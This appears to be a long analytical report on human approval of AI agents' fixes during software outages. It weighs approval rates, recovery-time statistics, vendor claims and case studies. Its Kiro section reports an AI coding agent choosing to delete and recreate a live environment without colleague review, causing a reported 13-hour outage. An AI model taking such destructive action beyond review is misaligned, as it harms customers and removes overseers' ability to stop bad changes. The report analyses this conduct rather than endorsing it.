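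Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, looked at one week of programming sessions, rather than outages, with Kiro's command-line version. Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of its actions, and users approved 97.1% of the requests, so they refused about five of every 1,000 actions. In 13.4% of sessions, users had turned approvals off from the start. Giri and Raina warn that constant requests tire people and make them more likely to miss an unsafe action.

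An on-call engineer sees far fewer requests, so this kind of fatigue may matter less at night than the pressure to restore service.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that nobody is checking. If 3% of an agent's proposals are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of all proposals, and so does a careless one who rejects 3% at random.

A survey gives more direct evidence that people skip checks they know they should make. SonarSource, which sells code-checking software, surveyed 1,100 developers for a report published in January 2026. According to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, 96% didn't trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to their project. An analyst quoted in the article blames pressure to deliver faster. SonarSource benefits if companies worry about unchecked code, and developers at their desks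 face different pressure from engineers in an outage. Even so, the results suggest that distrusting a machine isn't enough to make people always check its work.

*Implementing technology change*, a report by the British regulator the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), covers more than a million changes that financial firms made to their live systems in 2019. The firms' approval boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards didn't reject a single one all year. The FCA questions whether such boards work as a check, though they may also improve proposals, or discourage bad ones, before the board decides.

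Emergency changes are more like outage fixes than other changes are, because firms often make them in response to an incident and hurry the usual checks. In the FCA's data, 1.5% of about 33,000 emergency changes caused a new incident, slightly less than the 1.6% for all changes. The FCA suggests that people may be more careful in an emergency, but also that firms may not record a new incident when a fix goes wrong during an existing one.

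These figures don't measure how many bad changes the reviewers stopped, because careful review of poor proposals can produce the same failure rate as careless review of better ones. If reviewers never refuse good changes and catch 60% of bad ones, a failure rate of 1.5% among approved changes means that about one proposal in 27 was bad. If they catch only 10% of bad changes, the same failure rate means that about one in 60 was bad.

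### Approval by people outside the team

The best-known statistical case against approval comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme that surveys software teams. *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, draws on the surveys from 2014 to 2017. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* quotes the book's main result, that approval by an outside body, such as a manager or a board, was "negatively correlated" with restore time, the time it takes to get a service working again. This must mean that teams with outside approval recovered more slowly, since the book concludes that such approval doesn't make systems more stable, though the literal meaning is that they recovered faster. Outside approval had no correlation with the share of changes that fail.

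DORA studied the question again in 2019. Its *Streamlining change approval* reports that outside approval harmed software delivery, with no evidence of fewer failed changes.

These correlations have several possible explanations. Companies may add approvals because their systems are unreliable. DORA says that organisations often respond to stability problems this way, though it believes the extra approvals then make matters worse. A third factor may also lead to both the approvals and the poor reliability. For example, a bank with old, fragile software may have a strict approval board and also take a long time to recover from outages.

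A higher incident rate among changes that get more scrutiny doesn't mean that the scrutiny caused the incidents. Major changes generally get more scrutiny than others, and in the FCA's data 3.8% of them caused incidents, compared with 1.6% of all changes. The firms attributed the failures to the complexity of major changes and the difficulty of breaking them into smaller parts.

For the same reason, the lack of a link between approval and failed changes doesn't prove that approval is useless. If companies with riskier changes are more likely to require approval, and approval stops some of the bad changes, those companies could end up with the same failure rate as companies that don't require it.

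The findings also may not apply to outages. DORA explains the harm by saying that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in large batches, which are riskier. During an outage, an agent proposes one fix at a time, so changes don't accumulate. Waiting for approval still causes delay, but without most of the extra risk that DORA describes.

DORA recommends review by a colleague who knows the work, backed by automated tests, and a normal process fast enough to use in emergencies. An on-call engineer who knows the failing service is more like that colleague than like an outside board. DORA's findings are therefore mainly evidence against making the engineer also wait for a manager.

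*The New Change Management*, from the technology research firm Forrester, reports a similar result from separate research. Good change management was associated with better availability, but sending every change to a board was not. This is also a correlation, but it is consistent with the idea that review helps most when companies reserve it for risky changes.

### How many teams let agents act alone

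In May 2026, the analyst firm theCUBE Research surveyed 330 IT professionals about how they use AI in decisions about computer networks. TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma* reports the results.

| Use of AI in networking decisions | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Alerts only | 1.2% |
| Recommendations only | 10% |
| Recommendations, with a person triggering the automated action | 60% |
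| Autonomous actions | 28.5% |

Requiring a person to trigger the action is close to an approval gate, and it was twice as common as letting the AI act alone. Bob Laliberte, the analyst who ran the survey, said autonomous action was usually at about 20% in his earlier surveys. With 330 respondents, chance could move the new figure by about five percentage points either way, so the increase is probably real if the samples were similar. But the earlier results he described had three categories instead of four, which makes the comparison less certain.

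The 28.5% also comes from a question about networks, where an autonomous action could be as minor as moving traffic off a slow connection, so it doesn't mean that more than a quarter of teams let agents repair outages unsupervised. When Laliberte asked about the biggest barrier to autonomous action, 59.7% chose trust, or the time needed to test the technology and get comfortable with it.

TechTarget names no sponsor for the survey. The affiliated video channel, theCUBE, is a paid media partner of Amazon's annual cloud conference, although it says sponsors have no control over its content.

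Omdia, an analyst firm in the same group as TechTarget, surveyed 400 IT and cybersecurity professionals in North America, and 81% named IT operations as an area where they were using, testing or planning to use AI agents. This figure is easy to misread because it includes companies that have only a plan, and agents that only read logs.

Some vendors now want agents to command the incident as well. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, December 2026) describes a NeuBird AI product that makes an agent the incident commander and brings people in when it needs their judgement. NeuBird's president said the product could build and roll out a security patch, subject to the customer's own approvals, in "milliseconds to seconds". Nobody can read a proposal in a few milliseconds, so either those approvals are rules the customer set in advance or the figure excludes the wait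 for a person.

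## Before-and-after measurements: what faster recovery with AI agents shows

Google, Amazon and Microsoft have all published figures in which services recover faster when AI helps engineers. The implications for human approval depend on which part of the outage became shorter. An agent that finds the cause in five minutes instead of 50 saves 45 minutes whether or not a person must then approve its fix.

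### Google's 10% and 44%

The most carefully designed measurement is an A/B test of a tool at Google. When someone declares an incident, a language model goes through monitoring data, logs, written instructions and records of similar incidents, then suggests one likely cause and some steps for checking it. Engineers still choose the fix and carry it out. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that the suggestions cut MTTM by 10% compared with a group that didn't have the tool. The paper doesn't give the number of incidents or a margin of error.

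Google's investigation dashboards appear to save more time. Each one gathers the evidence about a single incident and draws on over a hundred automated checks written by product teams. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that the dashboards cut MTTM by roughly 44% for "supported incidents", but they don't explain how they made the comparison. If an incident counts as supported when one of the checks fits the fault, these were probably familiar problems that people could fix quickly anyway. The company-wide effect also depends on how many incidents are supported. If a quarter are, and they last about as long as the others, a 44% cut lowers the overall average by 11%.

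Engineers still decide whether to start a fix, but they can start some directly from the dashboard, so part of the 44% may come from carrying out fixes faster.

### What AWS customers report

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, made its DevOps Agent generally available in March. AWS says customers and partners reported "up to 75% lower MTTR" during the trial period (AWS, 2026), so 75% is the best result, not a typical one.

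Applied Data Finance, an American consumer lender, reports actual recovery times in AWS's published collection of customer stories. Its engineers used to search several monitoring systems by hand and often had to wait for a senior colleague. After the company connected the agent to its logs, MTTR for infrastructure incidents fell 64%, from 9.07 hours to 3.25. The company doesn't say how many incidents it averaged. An eight-minute wait for approval, like the invented shop's, would be 1.5% of the old recovery time and 4% of the new one, so the approval step can account for little of this improvement.

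Amazon's advertising business reports that, across nine teams, investigation time fell by 58% but mean time to resolution fell by only 33%, while the number of incidents stayed about the same. If only the investigation became faster, its share of resolution time fell from about 57% to 36%. The other 64% would then go to everything else, such as waiting for people and preparing, approving and deploying a fix. These gains came before the teams began experimenting with further agents that propose and ship fixes on their own.

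Other customers use the term mean time to resolution (MTTR) for investigation time alone. NCS Australia, which manages computer systems for other companies, reports a 73% reduction in MTTR, but the times it gives are for investigation, which fell 80%, from 25 minutes to five. Lancom Technology describes a fall in investigation time from one or two hours to ten minutes as an 83–92% reduction in MTTR, which would be correct only if the fix itself took no time.

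Some of the baselines are guesses. Western Governors University, an online university in the United States, resolved one disruption in 28 minutes with an AI agent and estimated that it would have taken two hours without the agent, a 77% improvement. People may be good at estimating how long a familiar job takes, but one incident with a guessed baseline isn't enough to establish a general rate of improvement.

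### Microsoft's counts

Microsoft reports that its Azure SRE Agent autonomously handled more than 35,000 incidents inside the company in nine months and saved over 50,000 hours of developers' time (AbdulAziz, 2026, *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows*). That is about 1.4 hours saved per incident.

Neither count measures downtime. An agent can save an engineer an hour of reading without shortening the outage, for example if the engineer would have done the reading after service was restored. "Handled" is also a broad word. One Microsoft engineer praises the agent for dealing with quota requests (customers asking for more capacity), which needn't involve a failure.

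AbdulAziz gives one recovery time, and it shows the sharpest drop in any of these accounts. The team behind Azure App Service, which hosts websites, cut its time to mitigate live incidents from an average of 40.5 hours with people alone to three minutes.

Three minutes is less than a paged engineer typically takes to post a first message, so the agent probably made many of these fixes without waiting for anyone. App Service is therefore the closest of the published cases to a test of removing people from the decision. But an incident that could go unmitigated for 40 hours was probably not an emergency, and much of the old average may have been time spent waiting in a queue. AbdulAziz doesn't say whether the two figures cover the same kinds of incident.

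With an approval step, the team would keep almost all of the time it saved. If an engineer took eight minutes to accept each fix, mitigation would take 11 minutes instead of three, which would preserve 99.7% of the saving. The team would lose much more only if the proposed fixes went back into the queue.

### A larger fall that owes little to AI

Krafton, the South Korean publisher of the video game *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, cut its mean time to repair by 81%, from 53.5 minutes to 10.3. That is a bigger reduction than the best one AWS advertised for the trial. Junghun Kim, an engineer at Krafton, presented the figures at a conference in June 2026. TechTarget's *Datadog shops* reports that he credited the company's response platform, "not some sort of AI magic", for the improvement.

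He used "platform" to mean a way of working more than a product. Over nine years, Krafton replaced five monitoring tools with one, recorded who owns each piece of code, defined how severe each kind of incident is, and changed how its teams hand work to each other. Detection time fell from 8.8 minutes to 1.6. The number of incidents fell from 107 in 2024 to 24 in roughly the first five months of 2026, about half the earlier rate.

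AI assistants help Krafton's engineers search for causes and write up incidents, so they may partly explain the faster recovery. But people were making the decisions when Krafton reached its average of about ten minutes. Kim said that AI can still misjudge an incident, and that letting it take a critical action that is hard to undo would be too risky.

A company that buys an agent often improves its monitoring and instructions at the same time, because the agent needs them. A before-and-after comparison can then attribute the benefits of work like Krafton's to the agent. At Applied Data Finance, for example, the time for a recovery drill fell from two and a half hours to an hour and 42 minutes after the company added the agent to an automated workflow that one engineer starts with a click. The workflow might have saved much of that time without the agent.

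| Who reported the gain | Comparison | Result | What became faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, suggested causes | A/B test | MTTM down 10% | Finding the cause |
| Google, dashboards | No method given | MTTM down about 44% for supported incidents | Finding the cause, perhaps starting the fix |
| Applied Data Finance | Before and after | MTTR from 9.07 to 3.25 hours | Mainly investigation |
| Amazon's advertising business | Before and after, nine teams | Mean time to resolution down 33% | Investigation, down 58% |
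| Azure App Service | With the agent and with people alone | Mitigation from 40.5 hours to 3 minutes | Everything up to mitigation |
| Krafton | Before and after years of changes | Mean time to repair from 53.5 to 10.3 minutes | Detection and repair |

### From faster diagnosis to no approval

None of these gains comes from comparing the same agent with and without human approval. An agent could greatly speed up recovery while still needing approval, as seems to have happened at Applied Data Finance, and in a headline that gain would look the same as one from removing approval.

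Part of the improvement comes from how soon the agent starts. AWS's agent begins investigating as soon as an alarm arrives, according to InfoQ's *AWS Announces General Availability of DevOps Agent for Automated Incident Investigation*. An organisation can get this benefit and still require human approval.

A better argument for examining approval is that faster diagnosis makes it a larger share of the remaining downtime. Blazeclan, an Indian company that manages cloud systems, tested AWS's agent on five incidents. The agent found the cause in six minutes on average, but resolution took 25 to 30 minutes. Roughly 20 minutes therefore passed after the diagnosis, and a faster agent could not have shortened that time. Blazeclan doesn't break down those 20 minutes. Removing approval would help a great deal if most of them were spent waiting for it, but hardly at all if they were spent applying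 the fix and checking that it had worked.

Faster recovery with AI agents makes approval latency more worth measuring, but the before-and-after comparisons don't measure it or count the bad fixes that approvers stopped.

Google's AI Operator acts alone on minor incidents and needs approval for critical operations, but comparing those two groups would be a misleading way to measure the effect of approval. Minor incidents are probably easier to fix, and a mistake in one does less damage, so the agent would look faster and safer without approval even if approval made no difference.

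### Why average recovery time misleads

A fall in MTTR is weak evidence even of faster diagnosis, because a few long outages largely determine the mean. If Krafton's 24 incidents in 2026 averaged 10.3 minutes, one more lasting three hours would raise the average to about 17 minutes.

Real incident durations have this lopsided shape. According to InfoQ, more than half of the incidents in the first report from the VOID, a public database of software failures, ended within two hours, while a few lasted far longer. *Measuring Incident Duration* describes a typical pattern, based on one company in Davidovič's study, in which 5% of incidents end within nine minutes, half end within 70 minutes, and 5% last more than nine hours. These durations follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. The mean is about 153 minutes, over twice the median, and the longest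 tenth of incidents account for nearly half of all downtime.

In 2021, Davidovič used simulations to test whether MTTR can reveal a real improvement when durations vary this much. For each of three companies, he drew two random groups of incidents from its records, shortened every incident in one group by 10% and compared the two means, repeating the process many times. According to Blameless' *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?*, MTTR looked worse despite the improvement in 38% of the simulations for the first company, 40% for the second and 20% for the third.

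The third company did better mainly because it had more incidents. It had 609 in 2019, compared with 173 and 103 at the other two, according to slides from a USENIX conference talk.

Courtney Nash, who ran the VOID, repeated the experiment with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies. She reports in *Rethinking Reliability* (2022) that MTTR appeared to get longer about a third of the time, even though the simulated change had shortened the incidents.

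MTTR also often falls when nothing has improved, and this error matters more for vendors' success stories. With the durations in *Measuring Incident Duration* and 100 incidents in each period, about 7% of companies would see their MTTR fall by a third or more by chance. The share would be higher with fewer incidents. A vendor with hundreds of customers could publish many such cases, and would be unlikely to include customers whose MTTR rose.

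A change in the mix of incidents can make MTTR misleading even without random variation. Suppose a company has 80 incidents of ten minutes and 20 of three hours, so its MTTR is 44 minutes. It then installs an agent that fixes 60 of the short ones so quickly that nobody records them. Downtime falls, but MTTR rises to 95 minutes because long incidents now make up half of those recorded. If the agent instead opens a record for 100 minor faults that used to go unnoticed, and closes each in five minutes, MTTR falls to 24.5 minutes although no outage has become shorter.

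Nash also found essentially no correlation between duration and severity in the roughly 7,000 incidents. One incident at the video company Wistia lasted 116 hours, but it involved a log update that nobody was very worried about. The start and end times are often matters of judgement too. In its 2022 report, the VOID recommended retiring MTTR as a measure of reliability.

That seems too sweeping for an approval decision, since a team with a downtime budget has to care about minutes. *Measuring Incident Duration* takes a middle position, arguing that durations are useful given enough of them and a better average than the mean.

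### What a large randomised comparison can settle

*Measuring Incident Duration* recommends the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the durations and converts the result back into minutes. A ten-hour outage then counts for much less than in an ordinary mean. The paper simulated thousands of comparisons this way and counted how often a standard statistical test detected a real reduction.

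| True reduction | Incidents in each group | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 8% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 47% |
| 10% | 2,000 | 76% |
| 10% | 4,000 | 96% |
| 25% | 100 | 36% |
| 50% | 100 | 98% |

A company with 100 incidents a year would need 40 years of data before a change and 40 years after it to reliably detect a 10% reduction. Google has enough incidents to do it much faster, so its 10% figure deserves more trust than many larger claims. A fall of 64%, like Applied Data Finance's, would be easy to detect with 100 incidents in each period, but its exact size would still be uncertain. In the simulations, a true reduction of 50% produced measured reductions ranging from 7% to 74%.

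Random assignment also accounts for changes in the mix of incidents. If chance determines which incidents get the AI's suggestions, both groups should contain about the same share of long outages, minor faults and night-time pages. A new monitoring system would affect both groups equally, and vague start and end times would too, unless the tool changes when people record them.

A large randomised test thus answers the objections about luck and mix. It can't make a test of suggestions into a test of approval.

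Testing the effect of approval would require randomising it. For the kinds of fix it is prepared to run unapproved, a company could randomly assign each of the agent's proposals to run immediately or wait for the engineer. This would measure how much harm the approvers prevent, which can't be worked out from timestamps alone. If one proposal in 20 is harmful and approvers stop 60% of those, 5% of the fixes that run immediately would do damage, compared with 2% of the proposals that wait. Detecting that difference with reasonable confidence would take roughly 590 proposals in each group.

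Even this experiment could mislead if it used the wrong average. Medians and geometric means are reliable because they give little weight to rare, very long outages, but preventing those outages is the main reason for having an approver. Suppose a company has 200 outages of an hour each and removes an eight-minute approval from all of them. Two bad fixes that an approver would have caught then add 20 hours of downtime each. The median falls from 60 minutes to 52, but total downtime rises from 200 hours to about 213. To avoid mistaking this for a success, the company would have to report total downtime and harmful fixes alongside the typical recovery time.

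### How often the agents are wrong

AWS also reports "94% root cause accuracy" from its agent's trial. This figure ends a list that begins with "up to", so it may also be the best result. Individual customers' published figures vary widely.

| Who tested AWS's agent | Number of investigations | Share with the right cause |
|---|---|---|
| MegazoneCloud | 28 | 66–72% |
| CloudThat | 50 | 84% |
| Audible | Not given | 84% |
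| Axrail | 5 | 100% |
| NCS Australia | Not given | 100% |

All of these results come from AWS's collection of customer accounts, and none is an independent benchmark. Amazon owns Audible, and the other four companies manage or sell services on AWS. The tests are also small. An agent that is right only 55% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting five out of five, as Axrail's did. With only 28 investigations at MegazoneCloud, the true accuracy could be about 17 percentage points higher or lower than the measured rate. MegazoneCloud's agent did better on problems with containers, a common way of packaging programs, where it was 80% accurate, so a company's own figure will depend on what usually breaks in its systems.

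MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* reports that AWS has introduced a successor, Ops Agent. These error rates may not apply to it.

Measured accuracy also depends on who decides what the right answer was. Google grades its test incidents by the quality of their labels, with programs labeling the lowest grade and human experts checking the highest. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that scoring an agent against the automatic labels gives a misleading figure, so experts regularly check a varied sample and use it to correct the rest. It's unclear from the customer accounts who judged the agent's diagnoses. An engineer convinced by the agent's explanation may count it as correct without finding the cause independently.

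Google runs its tests nightly on recent incidents, and AI Operator has worked on thousands of real incidents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues show one incident that it diagnosed and fixed correctly and one that it got wrong, but they don't publish its error rate.

For an approval gate, a missing answer is much less dangerous than a wrong one. CloudThat reports 84% accuracy but also "zero false positives". Both could be true if the agent named no cause in the other eight investigations. An engineer would have had to start from scratch, but would have had no bad proposal to approve. If the agent instead named the wrong cause in all eight, approvers would have had to catch a mistake in about one case in six. Google separately measures precision (the share of the agent's answers that are right) and recall (the share of incidents for which it finds the right answer). The break-even formula depends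 on the errors among proposals, so calculating it requires precision, which a single accuracy figure may not provide.

### A right diagnosis and a safe fix

An agent can correctly identify the cause of an outage and still propose a harmful fix. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a case that is likely to become more common as AI writes more code. The agent correctly traces an outage to a faulty change. Going back to the last version that worked would remove that change, but developers may have added dozens of others since then, and these would be lost too, including repairs to other bugs or security holes. Google calls this the Intervening Pull Request Problem, after the requests developers make to add their changes. It prefers to switch off only the faulty feature or to write a small correction.

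Recovery figures can also miss a bad permissions fix. MegazoneCloud praises AWS's agent for finding the exact settings behind "access denied" errors and supplying a corrected policy that its teams could apply immediately. But even when the diagnosis is right, a policy that grants too much access also makes the error disappear. Service returns and MTTR falls, but the company's recovery figures won't show the security hole this creates.

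An agent that misidentifies the program causing an outage may propose a restart that takes a minute and fixes nothing. It may even restore service without finding the actual fault.

The share of wrong diagnoses is a poor substitute for the share of harmful fixes. Suppose an agent finds the right cause in 94 of 100 incidents. If three of its six wrong diagnoses and two of its 94 right ones lead to harmful fixes, there are five harmful fixes, two of which come with a correct explanation. Those two are probably the hardest for an approver to catch, because checking the agent's evidence would only confirm that it was right about the cause.

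## Case reports: fixes that were unreviewed, hurried or delayed

Reports on single outages follow people's decisions step by step, so unlike average recovery times, they sometimes show how a harmful fix gets applied and how much damage it can do.

### An agent rebuilds an environment at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending, stopped working in one region. Two months later the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and came after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding assistant, make changes. Kiro had determined that it was best to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service runs.

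According to the newspaper, Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave the tools the same permissions as the engineer. A second person normally had to approve such a change, but the engineers involved didn't need approval.

Amazon replied the next day that the cause was user error in the form of misconfigured access controls, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions. It did not affect computing, storage or databases, and no customers inquired about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

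Amazon's account and the newspaper's conflict only in part. Amazon disputes the cause, but as TechTarget noted, it neither confirmed nor denied in its statement that the agent deleted the environment. Amazon called the interruption brief without giving a duration, so the 13-hour figure depends on the newspaper's sources. Neither account gives clock times.

Amazon and the Financial Times differ more sharply over an earlier incident involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that this second incident had affected AWS "entirely false". It had told the Financial Times that the incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, so an incident may have happened without customers noticing.

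By either account, no colleague had to review the agent's choice to delete the environment before it acted. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted it by hand, but an agent with those permissions can also make that choice itself. It is less clear whether the engineer approved the deletion. Kiro may have asked for authorisation and received it, or the engineer's settings may have let it proceed without asking. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests that the settings let it proceed.

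Delaying the change for review would have done little harm here. Neither account mentions customers waiting for it. Even if Cost Explorer had already been down, a colleague's half-hour review of the plan would have made the outage only about 4% longer. The colleague would also have had a fair chance of catching the problem, provided the request named the live environment and included the word "delete".

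Afterwards Amazon introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production systems, the ones customers use. It is unclear from this wording what the reviewer checks. If the reviewer approves only the engineer's access, an agent could still use that access to delete an environment without anyone else seeing the command.

Later retellings are worded with more certainty than the original accounts. *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026), a blog post that the AI Incident Database reposted, states as fact that Kiro acted without asking for permission. It also calls Kiro an internal tool, though Amazon sells it to customers. Such articles rely on the same anonymous sources, so they are not separate evidence.

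### An engineer follows an agent's advice

A more direct test of human approval would be an outage in which an agent proposed a harmful fix and a person approved it. No public report from 2026 appears to document one clearly, though companies may have unpublished cases.

The closest example comes from Amazon's shopping site, which had several outages early in the year. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It isn't clear whether the engineer was repairing an outage at the time. *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues* (Tom's Hardware) mentions a six-hour disruption of the main site, which may not be the same incident.

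People inside Amazon may have seen a wider problem. The Financial Times viewed two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about the outages. The earlier one listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone removed the reference before the meeting. Amazon says none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

In the same dispute, Amazon said the cause of the one incident was unrelated to AI and that its systems had let a user error have a broader impact than it should have. Assigning responsibility this way is defensible, since a person made the change, but it would hide the failures of an approval gate. If every harmful fix that a person accepts counts as human error, a company that requires approval for everything will record no agent errors, however bad its agent's proposals are.

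A reviewer would also have had trouble catching the outdated wiki. An engineer who checked the agent's source would have found a page that seemed to support the advice, and would have needed to notice the page's age or know the system well enough to doubt it.

### GitLab deletes the wrong database

GitLab, which hosts software projects, had a worse accident in 2017 that did not involve AI. The times below come from its *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017).

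| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January, about 17:20 | An engineer copies the live database for a test |
| About 19:00 | Load on the database rises, and many users have trouble posting comments |
| About 23:00 | The standby database falls too far behind the main one and stops copying it |
| About 23:30 | An engineer deletes the main database's files, thinking he is on the standby server |
| 1 February, 17:00 | The main data is back |
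| About 18:00 | GitLab finishes the recovery |

Before the standby could copy the main database again, the engineers had to empty the standby's data directory. They did so correctly, but the copying program then hung without a useful message. They raised a limit on connections, after which the main database would not restart until they lowered another setting. The copying program still hung. One engineer guessed that leftover files were in the way and tried to empty the directory again, but ran the command on the main server by mistake. He noticed and stopped it within a second or two, but only about 4.5 of some 300 gigabytes remained.

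The copying program the engineer was trying to repair was probably not stuck and may only have needed more time. It waits silently for the main server to start sending data, which can take up to ten minutes, according to the first account from GitLab (2017), published the next day. A colleague who wasn't there that night knew this, but GitLab's written instructions didn't mention it.

GitLab.com was down for about 18 hours and lost roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts, although the code survived. The regular backups had been failing because the backup program was the wrong version, and nobody had noticed because the receiving mail server rejected the program's warnings. GitLab recovered from the copy the engineer had happened to make for his test six hours earlier. Without it, the company would have lost almost 24 hours of data.

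People often blame this outage on exhaustion, as InfoQ's *Fatigue, Spam, and Lack of Backups Take down GitLab.com* (2017) does in its headline, and there is some support for that. GitLab's first account reports growing frustration and says the engineer had planned to stop work at about 23:00 local time but stayed because the copying problem appeared. However, the postmortem doesn't list tiredness or haste among the causes. Sleep inertia is also an unlikely explanation, since he had been working all evening and hadn't just woken up.

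The pressure to restore service was also weaker than in an outage. GitLab's chief executive, Sid Sijbrandij, told Increment, a magazine about software engineering, that the team wasn't working on a production outage and that the engineer wasn't on call. The standby was there to take over if the main database failed, so leaving it broken until morning would have been risky but wouldn't by itself have taken the site down.

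A second person might not have stopped the deletion. A colleague asked whether to empty the standby's directory could reasonably have agreed, because the team had already done so once. The engineer's mistake was running the command on the wrong server. A reviewer could have caught it only by seeing the command together with the server's name, or by knowing that the copying program was waiting normally. An approval gate for an agent can show the exact command and target, and it needs to ensure that nothing changes between approval and execution.

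After the outage, GitLab planned to make each server's command prompt easier to recognise, began copying the database every hour, and decided to give one person responsibility for backups. These remedies had little to do with approval. GitLab argued that engineers should be able to make mistakes and recover from them quickly. In the earlier break-even calculation, quicker recovery reduces *H*, the downtime that a wrong fix causes, without relying on anyone to catch the fix.

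### Thirty minutes from cause to rollout at Google

Delays are harder to study than deletions, because few reports record both when engineers understood a fault and when their fix took effect. Google's report on its worldwide cloud outage of 12 June 2025 records both times. Ventrata, a company affected by the outage, reproduces the report in full on its incident page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

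At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy change with blank fields entered the database behind Service Control, a program that checks requests to Google's cloud services. The database copied the change around the world within seconds, and Service Control began crashing in every region. The faulty code was two weeks old. It included a switch for turning off that part of the program, which Google calls a red button.

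| Time from the start | Progress |
|---|---|
| Within 2 minutes | Engineers are working on the incident |
| Within 10 minutes | They know the cause and are putting the red button in place |
| About 25 minutes | The red button is ready to roll out |
| Within 40 minutes | The rollout is complete and regions are starting to recover |
| Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | The large us-central1 region recovers fully |

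About 30 minutes therefore passed between finding the cause and finishing the rollout, split roughly evenly between preparation and rollout. The report mentions no wait for permission. Somebody may have had to approve the switch, but the engineers were already at work, so nobody had to be woken. Letting an agent press the red button without approval would have saved only the time, if any, that approval took.

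Customers waited much longer than 40 minutes. According to Google's preliminary summary, preserved in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), regions other than us-central1 were not all mitigated until 12:48, about two hours after the start. GitLab, by then a Google customer, was affected for two hours and 56 minutes, according to its *Incident Review* (2025).

Part of the later delay was deliberate. Copies of Service Control restarting together in us-central1 overloaded the database they all depended on, so engineers had to slow the restarts. A faster response at that point could have prolonged the outage. Waiting would have been most useful before the outage, when the faulty policy spread everywhere at once. Google concluded that data of this kind should spread gradually in future, with enough time to detect errors.

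### A decision made in the room at Cloudflare

On 2 July 2019, a new firewall rule used up the processing capacity of Cloudflare, whose worldwide network delivers and protects other companies' websites. The Register (2019) reports that the outage began at 13:42 UTC and that traffic fell by as much as 82%.

By 14:00 the team had identified the firewall as the cause. At 14:02, according to Cloudflare, someone proposed shutting it off everywhere, and the whole team looked at the chief technology officer, John Graham-Cumming. The team shut off the firewall at 14:09, and service returned to normal.

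Seven of the outage's 27 minutes came after the proposal, and permission seems to have taken only some of that time. Graham-Cumming writes that obstacles made reaching the shut-off "another story", and a short summary, BYU SE's *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, explains that the failure had also hit services the engineers needed for the repair. An approval gate can have the same weakness. If the login page or the chat program with the Approve button depends on the failing service, an engineer who is awake and willing to approve a fix may be unable to.

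Conditions were unusually good for a quick decision, since it was mid-afternoon in London and the team was in a conference room with the person who could decide on the proposal. At three in the morning, they might have had to wait for him to wake up.

### Holding back the restart in London

Google Cloud's report on an outage in its London region on 20 October 2026 describes engineers who knew how to restore a service but chose to wait. It also describes a safety check that blocked a necessary action.

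At 06:53 local time, a fault in an underground cable cut the power to a data centre. The emergency generators didn't start, because their controller detected voltage on a second supply line that staff had disconnected for repairs. The batteries could last only about five minutes. Staff tried to switch the building to a different supply remotely, but the controller blocked the transfer because of the same misleading reading. Servers lost power at 07:00, and staff had the standby supply working at 07:54.

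In this case, people proposed the right action and a machine blocked it, which counts as a mistaken refusal in the break-even formula. The report doesn't separate the minutes lost to the blocked transfer from the time the switch would have taken anyway.

Power returned to the server halls at 08:20. By 08:50, storage devices that had shut down abruptly were repairing themselves, and the responders decided not to restore services that would make the situation worse. They began letting traffic back in at 11:45, once they had verified the storage. These nearly three hours made up almost half of the main impact, which lasted six hours and eight minutes.

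Google says the responders acted to prevent data loss. The storage would have needed time to recover in any case, and the report doesn't estimate how much data an earlier restart would have destroyed, so readers can't calculate whether the whole wait was worthwhile. But all of the wait would lengthen an average recovery time, so a company that judged an agent only by how fast it restored service would reward it for restarting at 08:50.

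### Which cases become public

The 13-hour outage at Amazon and the 18-hour outage at GitLab show how much harm a wrong fix can do. But the break-even calculation depends on the harm from an average wrong fix, and people rarely write about average ones. Readers also can't tell from a single case how often wrong fixes happen. The December outage at Amazon might have been one bad result among a hundred changes that Kiro made to live systems, or among a hundred thousand.

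When an approver stops a bad fix, there is usually nothing to report. Suppose the invented shop's engineer had refused a rollback that would have damaged the order records, then spent 20 minutes finding another remedy. The shop's outage log would show an ordinary outage that took 20 minutes longer than it might have, but not the damage the engineer prevented.

Successful unapproved fixes are just as easy to miss. If an agent restarts a program at 03:06 and payments work again at 03:08, nobody has much reason to write about it. Newspapers won't cover an eight-minute wait for approval either. Microsoft's count of 35,000 incidents shows that successful unapproved fixes may be common, but it doesn't show which would have gone wrong or what an approver would have done.

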